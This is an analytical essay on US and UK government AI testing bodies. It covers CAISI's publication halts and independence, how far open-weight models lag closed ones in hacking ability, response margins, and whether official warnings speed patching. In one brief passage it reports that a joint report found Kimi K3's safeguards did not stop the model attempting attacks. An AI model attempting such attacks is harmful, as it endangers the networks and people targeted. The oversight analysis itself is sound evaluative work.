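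CAISI's most recent halt in publishing model reports began after 17 September. It had lasted 52 days when the Associated Press story appeared on ABC News, so the claim was accurate then. By 5 December the halt had lasted 79 days.

CAISI had gone longer without publishing before. It went 73 days between its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, 140 days between Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro, and 77 days between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Only the last gap included a reported order to stop. An evaluator who looked only at publication dates would have raised concerns in the spring, when there was no reported halt, and would have had little reason to in November.

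### Three losses that look alike from outside

When a testing body stops publishing reports or publishes less detailed ones, its staff may no longer be able to do the work, someone may be blocking publication, or outsiders may be influencing what it says. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, hiring testers won't help a body that isn't allowed to publish.

| Loss | Indicators | Who holds the data |
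|---|---|---|
| Skill | Turnover weighted by experience; share of staff who have run a full evaluation in the past six months; accuracy and time in repeat drills | Testing body |
| Authority to publish | Days from finished test to sign-off; share of finished tests with a published report | Testing body and its parent department |
| Independence | Changes that outside officials make to the testers' final draft; who chose which models to test | Testing body; an outside auditor should check |

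The little public evidence on CAISI's skill is reassuring. Transformer's two sources said in the summer that CAISI was still testing frontier models. Transformer also describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who leads its safety work. CAISI did not obviously slow down after the upheavals. It published on Kimi K3 a week after the model's release and three days after the department confirmed the director's resignation.

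But the Kimi K3 work began before Fall's departure became public, and the damage from losing a leader can take months to appear. The Associated Press reports other departures but not how many people left or what they knew. CAISI could settle the question by publishing its turnover and the share of its testers who have recently run a whole evaluation. Neither number would help an attacker.

The one good measurement of authority to publish is nearly the opposite of what the June story would lead you to expect. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, a month after the reported pause, and published it nine days later. But one published report is little evidence about whether others were blocked. A better indicator is the share of finished tests with a published report, which had reached about one in six by May 2026 if each test covered one model. If that share fell sharply while the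 number of finished tests stayed the same, the cause would be lost authority rather than lost skill.

Independence is the hardest to measure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics worry that findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry", but the story doesn't identify any altered finding. To detect such changes, a testing body could save the draft its testers approved and let an auditor compare it with the published version. Some changes are legitimate, such as removing instructions an attacker could use, so the auditor should separately count changes that alter a conclusion.

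The choice of which models to test matters as much as the wording. A body could report honestly on every model it tests and still mislead people if officials steered it away from companies they favoured. If, before asking permission, the testers listed the models they wanted to test, an auditor could see which ones officials removed.

A loss of independence can also make a body look better on the other indicators. Reports that never contradict the minister would cause less argument before sign-off, so the time from finished test to sign-off would fall. An evaluator who saw only that figure would think the institution had improved.

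A loss of capacity is hard to diagnose from outside. For example, according to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI's testers may be less skilled at finding vulnerabilities, fewer in number, or busy with Chinese models. They may also have found vulnerabilities that the companies or the government chose not to mention.

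### Measuring the decay itself

An evaluator can tell whether a body is getting slower by repeating the same task at intervals. Suppose the hypothetical body from the last section, which completed its later drill in 104 hours, does almost no testing for a year and then takes 126 hours to complete the next drill. Under the 20% learning curve, taking 21% longer implies that the body has about 55% of its old know-how, which gives a λ of about 0.95 a month.

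Drill times vary a lot for reasons other than decay. If total time varies as much between drills as the last section assumed, reliably detecting a 21% slowdown would take more than 100 drills in each period. Detecting even the 50% slowdown that corresponds to a λ of 0.90 would take about 24. Yearly drills can therefore reveal a collapse in a body's capacity, but not a gradual decline.

Changes in speed are easier to detect with smaller, more uniform tasks. Staff could spend an hour each month installing a model they haven't used before and reproducing a known score. If those times varied only a fifth as much as times for larger tasks, about five attempts in each period would be enough to detect a 21% change. The organisers should count only the first attempt after a break, because people relearn quickly and a second attempt would mostly measure relearning. *Procedural skill retention and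 decay* warns researchers about the same mistake.

The evaluator also has to separate forgetting from an increase in the difficulty of the work, which Thompson argued the shipyard estimates failed to do. One test is to keep an old model and its tests unchanged and have staff who weren't there the first time repeat the evaluation from the written records. If they can't reproduce the old result, the body has lost know-how. If they can, but new models still take longer, the new models are probably harder to evaluate.

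Staffing data can give an earlier warning than any of these. When only one person knows how to run the simulated network, the body will lose that ability if that person resigns, and its drill times will look normal until then. A table of tasks and the people who have recently done each one would show this risk.

### The case for moving closer to the White House

The reorganisation may not be a loss. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, three senior CAISI officials will report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. The Associated Press reports that some people expect the division to gain prominence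 and perhaps money.

The delay over DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence for this argument. If the former official's account is right, taking the Commerce Department out of the chain could have saved months. The Fable 5 order also supports it, since CAISI apparently had little influence on that order. Testers who sit near the decision-makers may find it easier to be heard.

The time a move could save now depends on how long finished results still take to be published. The GLM-5.2 report came out nine days after testing finished, so a quicker sign-off could have saved about nine days at most. If delays of that length are typical, a move would save much less time than R1 suggests.

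Shared control may not solve the problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, according to Reuters, but the coordination problems remained in October. Cairncross was also among the officials who ordered the pause in publication.

A second version of the argument favours the security agencies. According to Budd's letter, the June order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the cyberdefence agency, to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The head of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. These agencies know more about real attacks than CAISI does, and they already brief the people who would have to act.

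They have been losing capacity too. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials while cutting its staff, and that the National Security Agency lost its leadership in a political purge. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, often criticises the administration, but other reports also describe the cut to CISA's staff. Some officials also told the Journal that the order gives a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In the formula, the new group starts with a low K unless CAISI's testers join or train it. The evidence from the pizza stores suggests that know-how won't move between organisations by itself.

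To settle the argument, an evaluator needs to know when testers finished testing each model, when the responsible official received the result, and when that official decided whether to act, for the year before October 2026 and the year after. If the supporters are right, results should reach the official sooner and decisions should follow faster, while testing time stays the same. If testing slows down, CAISI has probably lost some of its testers because of the move.

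The same record should also show whether the decision cited the test and whether officials changed the test's conclusions, because speed alone would not answer the critics. Much of this would be classified, but an auditor with security clearance could publish the number of days and of changed conclusions without naming the models. If nobody collects these figures before the three officials settle into their roles, there will be no baseline for the new arrangement.

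## Whether a faster response is soon enough and good enough

A testing body could halve its response time and still act too late, because a dangerous capability may already have spread. The window is the time from when a capability first appears to when it is widely available, for example in an open-weight model. The margin is the window minus the response time. Suppose a hacking ability appears in a restricted model on day 0 and in a free one on day 150. The margin is 130 days if the warning comes on day 20, and −20 days if it comes on day 170.

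An evaluator has to measure the response time and the time available to respond from the same day. Counting the response from the day the government got the model makes the margin look bigger than it was, unless the evaluator adds the days before that.

An ability that first appears in an open-weight model has a window of zero, so every response to it has a negative margin. Testing open-weight models is still useful because it shows when the window closed for abilities that restricted models had first, and gives a rough idea of how long the next window will last.

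### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated the window for hacking. It matched each open-weight model with a closed model (one people can use only through a service the developer controls) that did about as well, and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the matching closed models by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

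CAISI makes similar estimates, which NIST published in its reports on the same two models.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model at a similar level | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
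| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |

The two institutes used different hacking tasks and both put GLM-5.2 about four months behind, which makes that figure the most reliable in the table. UK AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. A model can also stall on them because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The institute thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models because staff did not tune it for them, so the true gaps may be a little shorter.

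These gaps come from windows that have already closed. GLM-5.2 shows that the window for abilities like those of Opus 4.6 lasted about four months, but UK AISI warns that this does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the much bigger jump made by Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the old trend, they will reach Mythos Preview's level 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027.

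One of Mythos Preview's abilities spread much sooner. Moonshot released Kimi K3 100 days after Anthropic's announcement and planned to publish the weights by day 111. Like Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, though in only one of ten attempts. But it could not run its own code on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, so the window for that ability was still open. An evaluator has to specify the ability, and how reliably a model must show it, before measuring a window.

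### Turning test scores into months

CAISI gets its lag in months from item response theory, the exam-marking method it also used to fill in DeepSeek V4 Pro's incomplete hacking score. It works in four steps:

1. CAISI collects scores for the new model and many older ones. For V4 Pro it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.
2. It uses them to give each model an ability score. Every 400 points of ability multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)
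3. It plots each model's ability against its release date. It draws one straight line through the American models that set a new record when they came out and another through the Chinese ones.
4. It looks for the date at which American models had reached the new model's score. The months since then are the lag.

V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores give Opus 4.6 about three times V4 Pro's odds of success, or a 76% success rate, and GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, or 93%. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

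V4 Pro's score has an error margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American record rose by 460 points in roughly eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. At that rate, the error margin equals only about half a month of progress.

The choice of tests matters far more. NIST notes that DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak. Two of the tests use questions that are not public. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On mathematics contests, whose questions are public, V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

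A single ability score for each model hides differences like these. CAISI weighted its five fields equally in the V4 Pro report, and a different weighting would give a different lag. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted hacking separately and got a lag of four months instead of six, so an evaluator worried about cyberattacks should use the hacking figure.

Assuming that progress follows a straight line also adds uncertainty. In the GLM-5.2 report, NIST shades a band around each line showing the straight lines consistent with the data at the 95% level. The band allows for a steeper or flatter line, but not for progress that comes in jumps.

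### Margins after Mythos Preview

With windows of four and seven months (122 and 213 days), the responses to Mythos Preview have these margins, counted in days from Anthropic's announcement:

| Response | Day | Margin, 122-day window | Margin, 213-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI publishes its test | 6 | 116 | 207 |
| British ministers write to businesses | 8 | 114 | 205 |
| British financial authorities issue a statement | 38 | 84 | 175 |
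| CISA has full access | About 62 | 60 | 151 |
| Commission confirms ENISA is testing the successor model | 156 | −34 | 57 |

The British test would still have been in time if it had taken three weeks longer, so its speed gave businesses at most 22% more time to prepare. ENISA's wait for access could have used up the whole window. These margins assume that Mythos Preview's abilities spread as quickly as those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 did, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that many of those abilities will take longer to spread.

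### What the same delay costs as progress speeds up

If AI improves faster each year, a body that always takes 22 days to respond will have more progress to catch up with each year. One way to measure this is to estimate how much the best models improve while the government is working.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI staff estimated that the task length models could complete at this success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from their November 2025 estimate of every eight months.

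If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every T days, a delay of d days multiplies it by 2^(d/T). With T at 4.7 months, or 143 days, the length grows by 11% in the 22 days that CAISI took to test GLM-5.2, and 3.4-fold in the 253 days between the release of DeepSeek-R1 and the report on it. Starting from a model level with Sonnet 4.5, the length would reach 18 minutes after the shorter delay and 55 minutes after the longer one.

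| Delay | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 22 days | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| 253 days | 2.1-fold | 3.4-fold | 6.8-fold |

If AI progress becomes much faster, long delays will matter much more because the growth compounds, while short delays will still matter little. Cutting a 253-day delay to 100 days is therefore far more valuable than cutting a 22-day delay to seven.

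The 4.7-month doubling time is uncertain. Leaving out any one model changes it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would mean growth of between 4.1-fold and 3.2-fold over 253 days. Human experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. However, the institute calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's separate tests of software work.

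Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the institute had no harder short tasks left to measure it with. As of May, staff could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Either way, the 11% and 3.4-fold figures are probably too low for 2026.

Because AI capabilities improve in jumps, the harm a delay does also depends on when it falls. In April, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks, but the institute could not say how the model would do against better-defended ones. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into a better-protected network in every completed run. The institute had not planted a route in for them to find, and GPT-5.6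 Sol had failed every time. If the Mythos Preview report had taken 253 days, as the R1 report did, it would have come out on 16 December, and businesses would have read its reassuring caveat about well-defended networks two weeks after it went out of date.

Task length measures skill, not harm, so harm need not double when task length does. The calculation also assumes that someone would have used the earlier result.

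### Fast reports and thin ones

The seven-day report on Kimi K3 and the 22-day assessment of GLM-5.2 show what a testing body gives up for speed. NIST acknowledges that Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. In the longer assessment, CAISI had time to discover that GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on mathematics without a prompt its developer recommended. A rushed team could easily have missed that and reported the lower score.

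Some people who use these models for security work thought the Kimi K3 report understated the model's abilities. In an online discussion, one argued that Kimi K3 needs unusually many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), so the limit of 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones stopped it too early. Another replied that the limit was fair because every leading model does better with more tokens. The commenters were anonymous and none of them ran the longer test, but UK AISI had admitted to a similar bias in its own tests of GLM-5.2.

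Small samples are a bigger problem than the token limit. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten, which is consistent with most of the same range. The report's main finding, that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the best models, is true of the averages, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true success rate is 10%, seven attempts give an even chance of at least one success and 22 give a 90% chance.

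A model's score on the same benchmark can differ between reports. NIST gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench on 17 July, while the joint report on Kimi K3 lists GLM-5.2 at 24%. The reports do not explain the difference, which could come from different settings. Kimi K3 still ranks higher with 32%, but the difference between GLM-5.2's two scores is about a third of the gap between the models.

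Whether speed is worth the loss of accuracy depends on what officials will do with the report. Suppose a body can report after 7 days and be right 80% of the time, or after 22 days and be right 95% of the time. Waiting delays each report by 15 days and avoids 15 mistakes in every 100 reports, so it is worthwhile only if one mistake does at least as much damage as 100 days of delay. A mistaken warning to install security updates does much less damage than that, but a mistaken order to take a model off the market could do more. Publishing a quick report and then a full one lets officials use the first for warnings and wait for the second before giving orders.

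A target that counts only days encourages a body to write the quick report rather than the full one. Staff can meet a seven-day target by testing one ability, making fewer attempts or wording the conclusion so vaguely that nobody can prove it wrong. Drug reviewers faced similar pressure, and the drugs they approved just before deadlines later had more safety problems.

To guard against this, the evaluator should pair each speed figure with a figure for later correction:

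| Speed | Quality |
|---|---|
| Days to first report | Share of first reports whose main conclusion a fuller test reversed |
| Days to full report | Share of models that got a full report at all |
| Days from finding an error to publishing a correction | Whether the errors mostly made models look safer or more dangerous |

A body could keep its correction rate at zero by never testing a model twice, so another country's testers should repeat the tests behind some of its reports, chosen at random, a few months later. The body's staff should also give a probability for each main conclusion and state it in a form that the second test could contradict, such as "this model is better at hacking than GLM-5.2". With about six reports a year, one reversal moves the rate by 17 percentage points, so for the first few years reading each correction will be more useful than calculating the rate.

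The testing body also has to say what it corrected. NIST updated its V4 Pro report a day after releasing it and its Kimi K3 report 20 days after, but neither page lists the changes, so an outsider can't tell whether the updates fixed typos or wrong scores.

### Whether official warnings get software fixed sooner

A test published on day 6 protects nobody until someone acts on it. Since November 2021, the US cyberdefence agency, CISA, has kept a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to be using, so there is a large record of what organisations do after an official warning about a flaw. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, requires federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw within a set time, usually between one week and six months. Other organisations can read the catalogue but don't have to fix the flaws.

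The most detailed study is *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. It covers more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the catalogue. Its survival analysis includes unfixed flaws as censored observations. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one.

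Much of that difference comes from the severity of the listed flaws, not from the catalogue. Nearly 60% of them had the highest severity rating, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations fix severe flaws sooner anyway. Organisations fixed listed flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones at the highest rating and 1.8 times as fast at the next rating down, but there was almost no difference at medium severity. If listing alone sped up fixes, organisations should have fixed the listed medium-severity flaws faster too.

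The remaining gap among severe flaws could also have other causes. CISA lists a flaw only when attackers are already using it, and by then security teams may have heard about it from the press or the software's maker. Edwards found that organisations fixed flaws used in ransomware attacks about two and a half times as fast as other listed flaws, so they respond to how dangerous a flaw is as well as to whether CISA lists it.

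Comparing organisations that faced the same listing is more informative. On average, federal agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws by the deadline than everyone else did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For the most severe flaws, which had a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. Both groups saw the same warning on the same day, but only federal agencies had to obey it, which suggests that an order gets more flaws fixed on time than a warning alone. This isn't proof, because federal agencies may have been quicker than average before 2021, and Edwards also found that larger organisations fix flaws faster.

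CISA credits its catalogue with significantly speeding up federal agencies' repairs, according to SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative*. A difference-in-differences comparison with similar organisations outside the government would be a stronger test than CISA's assessment of its own programme.

Across all organisations, only 40% of the listed flaws were fixed by the deadline. Performance has since worsened, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company's annual report on data breaches. The 13,000 organisations in the report fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted hacking. Verizon's researchers blamed the number of flaws, saying there are often too many "and not enough time for patching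 all of them", CyberScoop reported.

Faster publication doesn't guarantee faster repair. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of the most severe software flaws, found that the time from registering a flaw to disclosing it had fallen to about 33 days by 2024, but that repairs remained slow, with a median time of 1,668 days. That is almost ten times Edwards's figure for listed flaws, so the two studies must measure repairs very differently. Healthcare and telecoms, which are regulated, fixed flaws sooner than other sectors, and the study offers regulation as the presumed cause.

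These repair times can use up a seemingly comfortable margin. If organisations had started on day 8, when British ministers wrote to them about Mythos Preview, and worked at the pace Edwards measured for listed flaws, half the flaws would still have been open on day 182. That is 60 days after the end of a four-month window but 31 days before the end of a seven-month one. Making repairs 10% faster would save 17 days, slightly more than the 15 days saved by cutting a test from 22 days to seven.

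### What AI warnings have changed

Officials have documented one rule change that AI helped cause. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced its deadline system with a new directive, BOD 26-04, citing among its reasons that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and an attack. The directive ranks each flaw by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must also check whether anyone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. They have until 7 December, 180 days after the order, to start meeting the new deadlines.

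Six days later FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, required the companies that provide those services to follow matching rules by the same date. The directive is only advice for everyone else. Butera, a CISA official, told AFCEA, an association for military and government technology specialists, that the agency's authority covers only federal civilian bodies.

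There is less evidence that government testers prompted this order. CISA's notice mentions AI only in general terms and cites no test by CAISI or UK AISI. CISA had received full access to Mythos Preview only days before the order, so its own work with the model is very unlikely to have prompted it.

The British link between test and warning is closer. UK AISI built the Zero Energy network in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyberdefence agency. A day after the institute published its results, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. A four-to-seven-month window starting at publication would give them until between April and July 2027. They may have less time, because the window opened when OpenAI first had the ability.

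A published test might also change what developers do. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Three months earlier, a British and American report had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If the report influenced Moonshot, it lengthened the window, which could be more useful than warnings. But there is no evidence that it did, and Moonshot may have been responding to growing fear of AI-powered hacking.

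Nobody appears to have published repair times from before and after an AI warning, so we don't know whether any warning has made organisations fix flaws sooner. Companies that scan the internet have the data. To judge the ministers' letter of 15 April, an evaluator could measure the daily rate at which British firms fixed severe flaws before and after it, and compare the change with that in a similar country that sent no letter. News of Mythos Preview reached both countries at the same time, so a difference would suggest that the letter had an effect.

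The new American deadlines allow a cleaner test. From 7 December, the three-day rule applies to flaws that meet all four criteria but not to those that meet three, and it binds agencies but not most companies. If agencies fix the first kind of flaw faster but not the second, and companies don't fix either kind faster, the deadline is the most likely cause. The evaluator would have to exclude FedRAMP's cloud providers, because their rules change on the same day. The evaluator would also have to count the flaws each organisation had to fix, because a longer list can slow repairs even when everyone is working faster.
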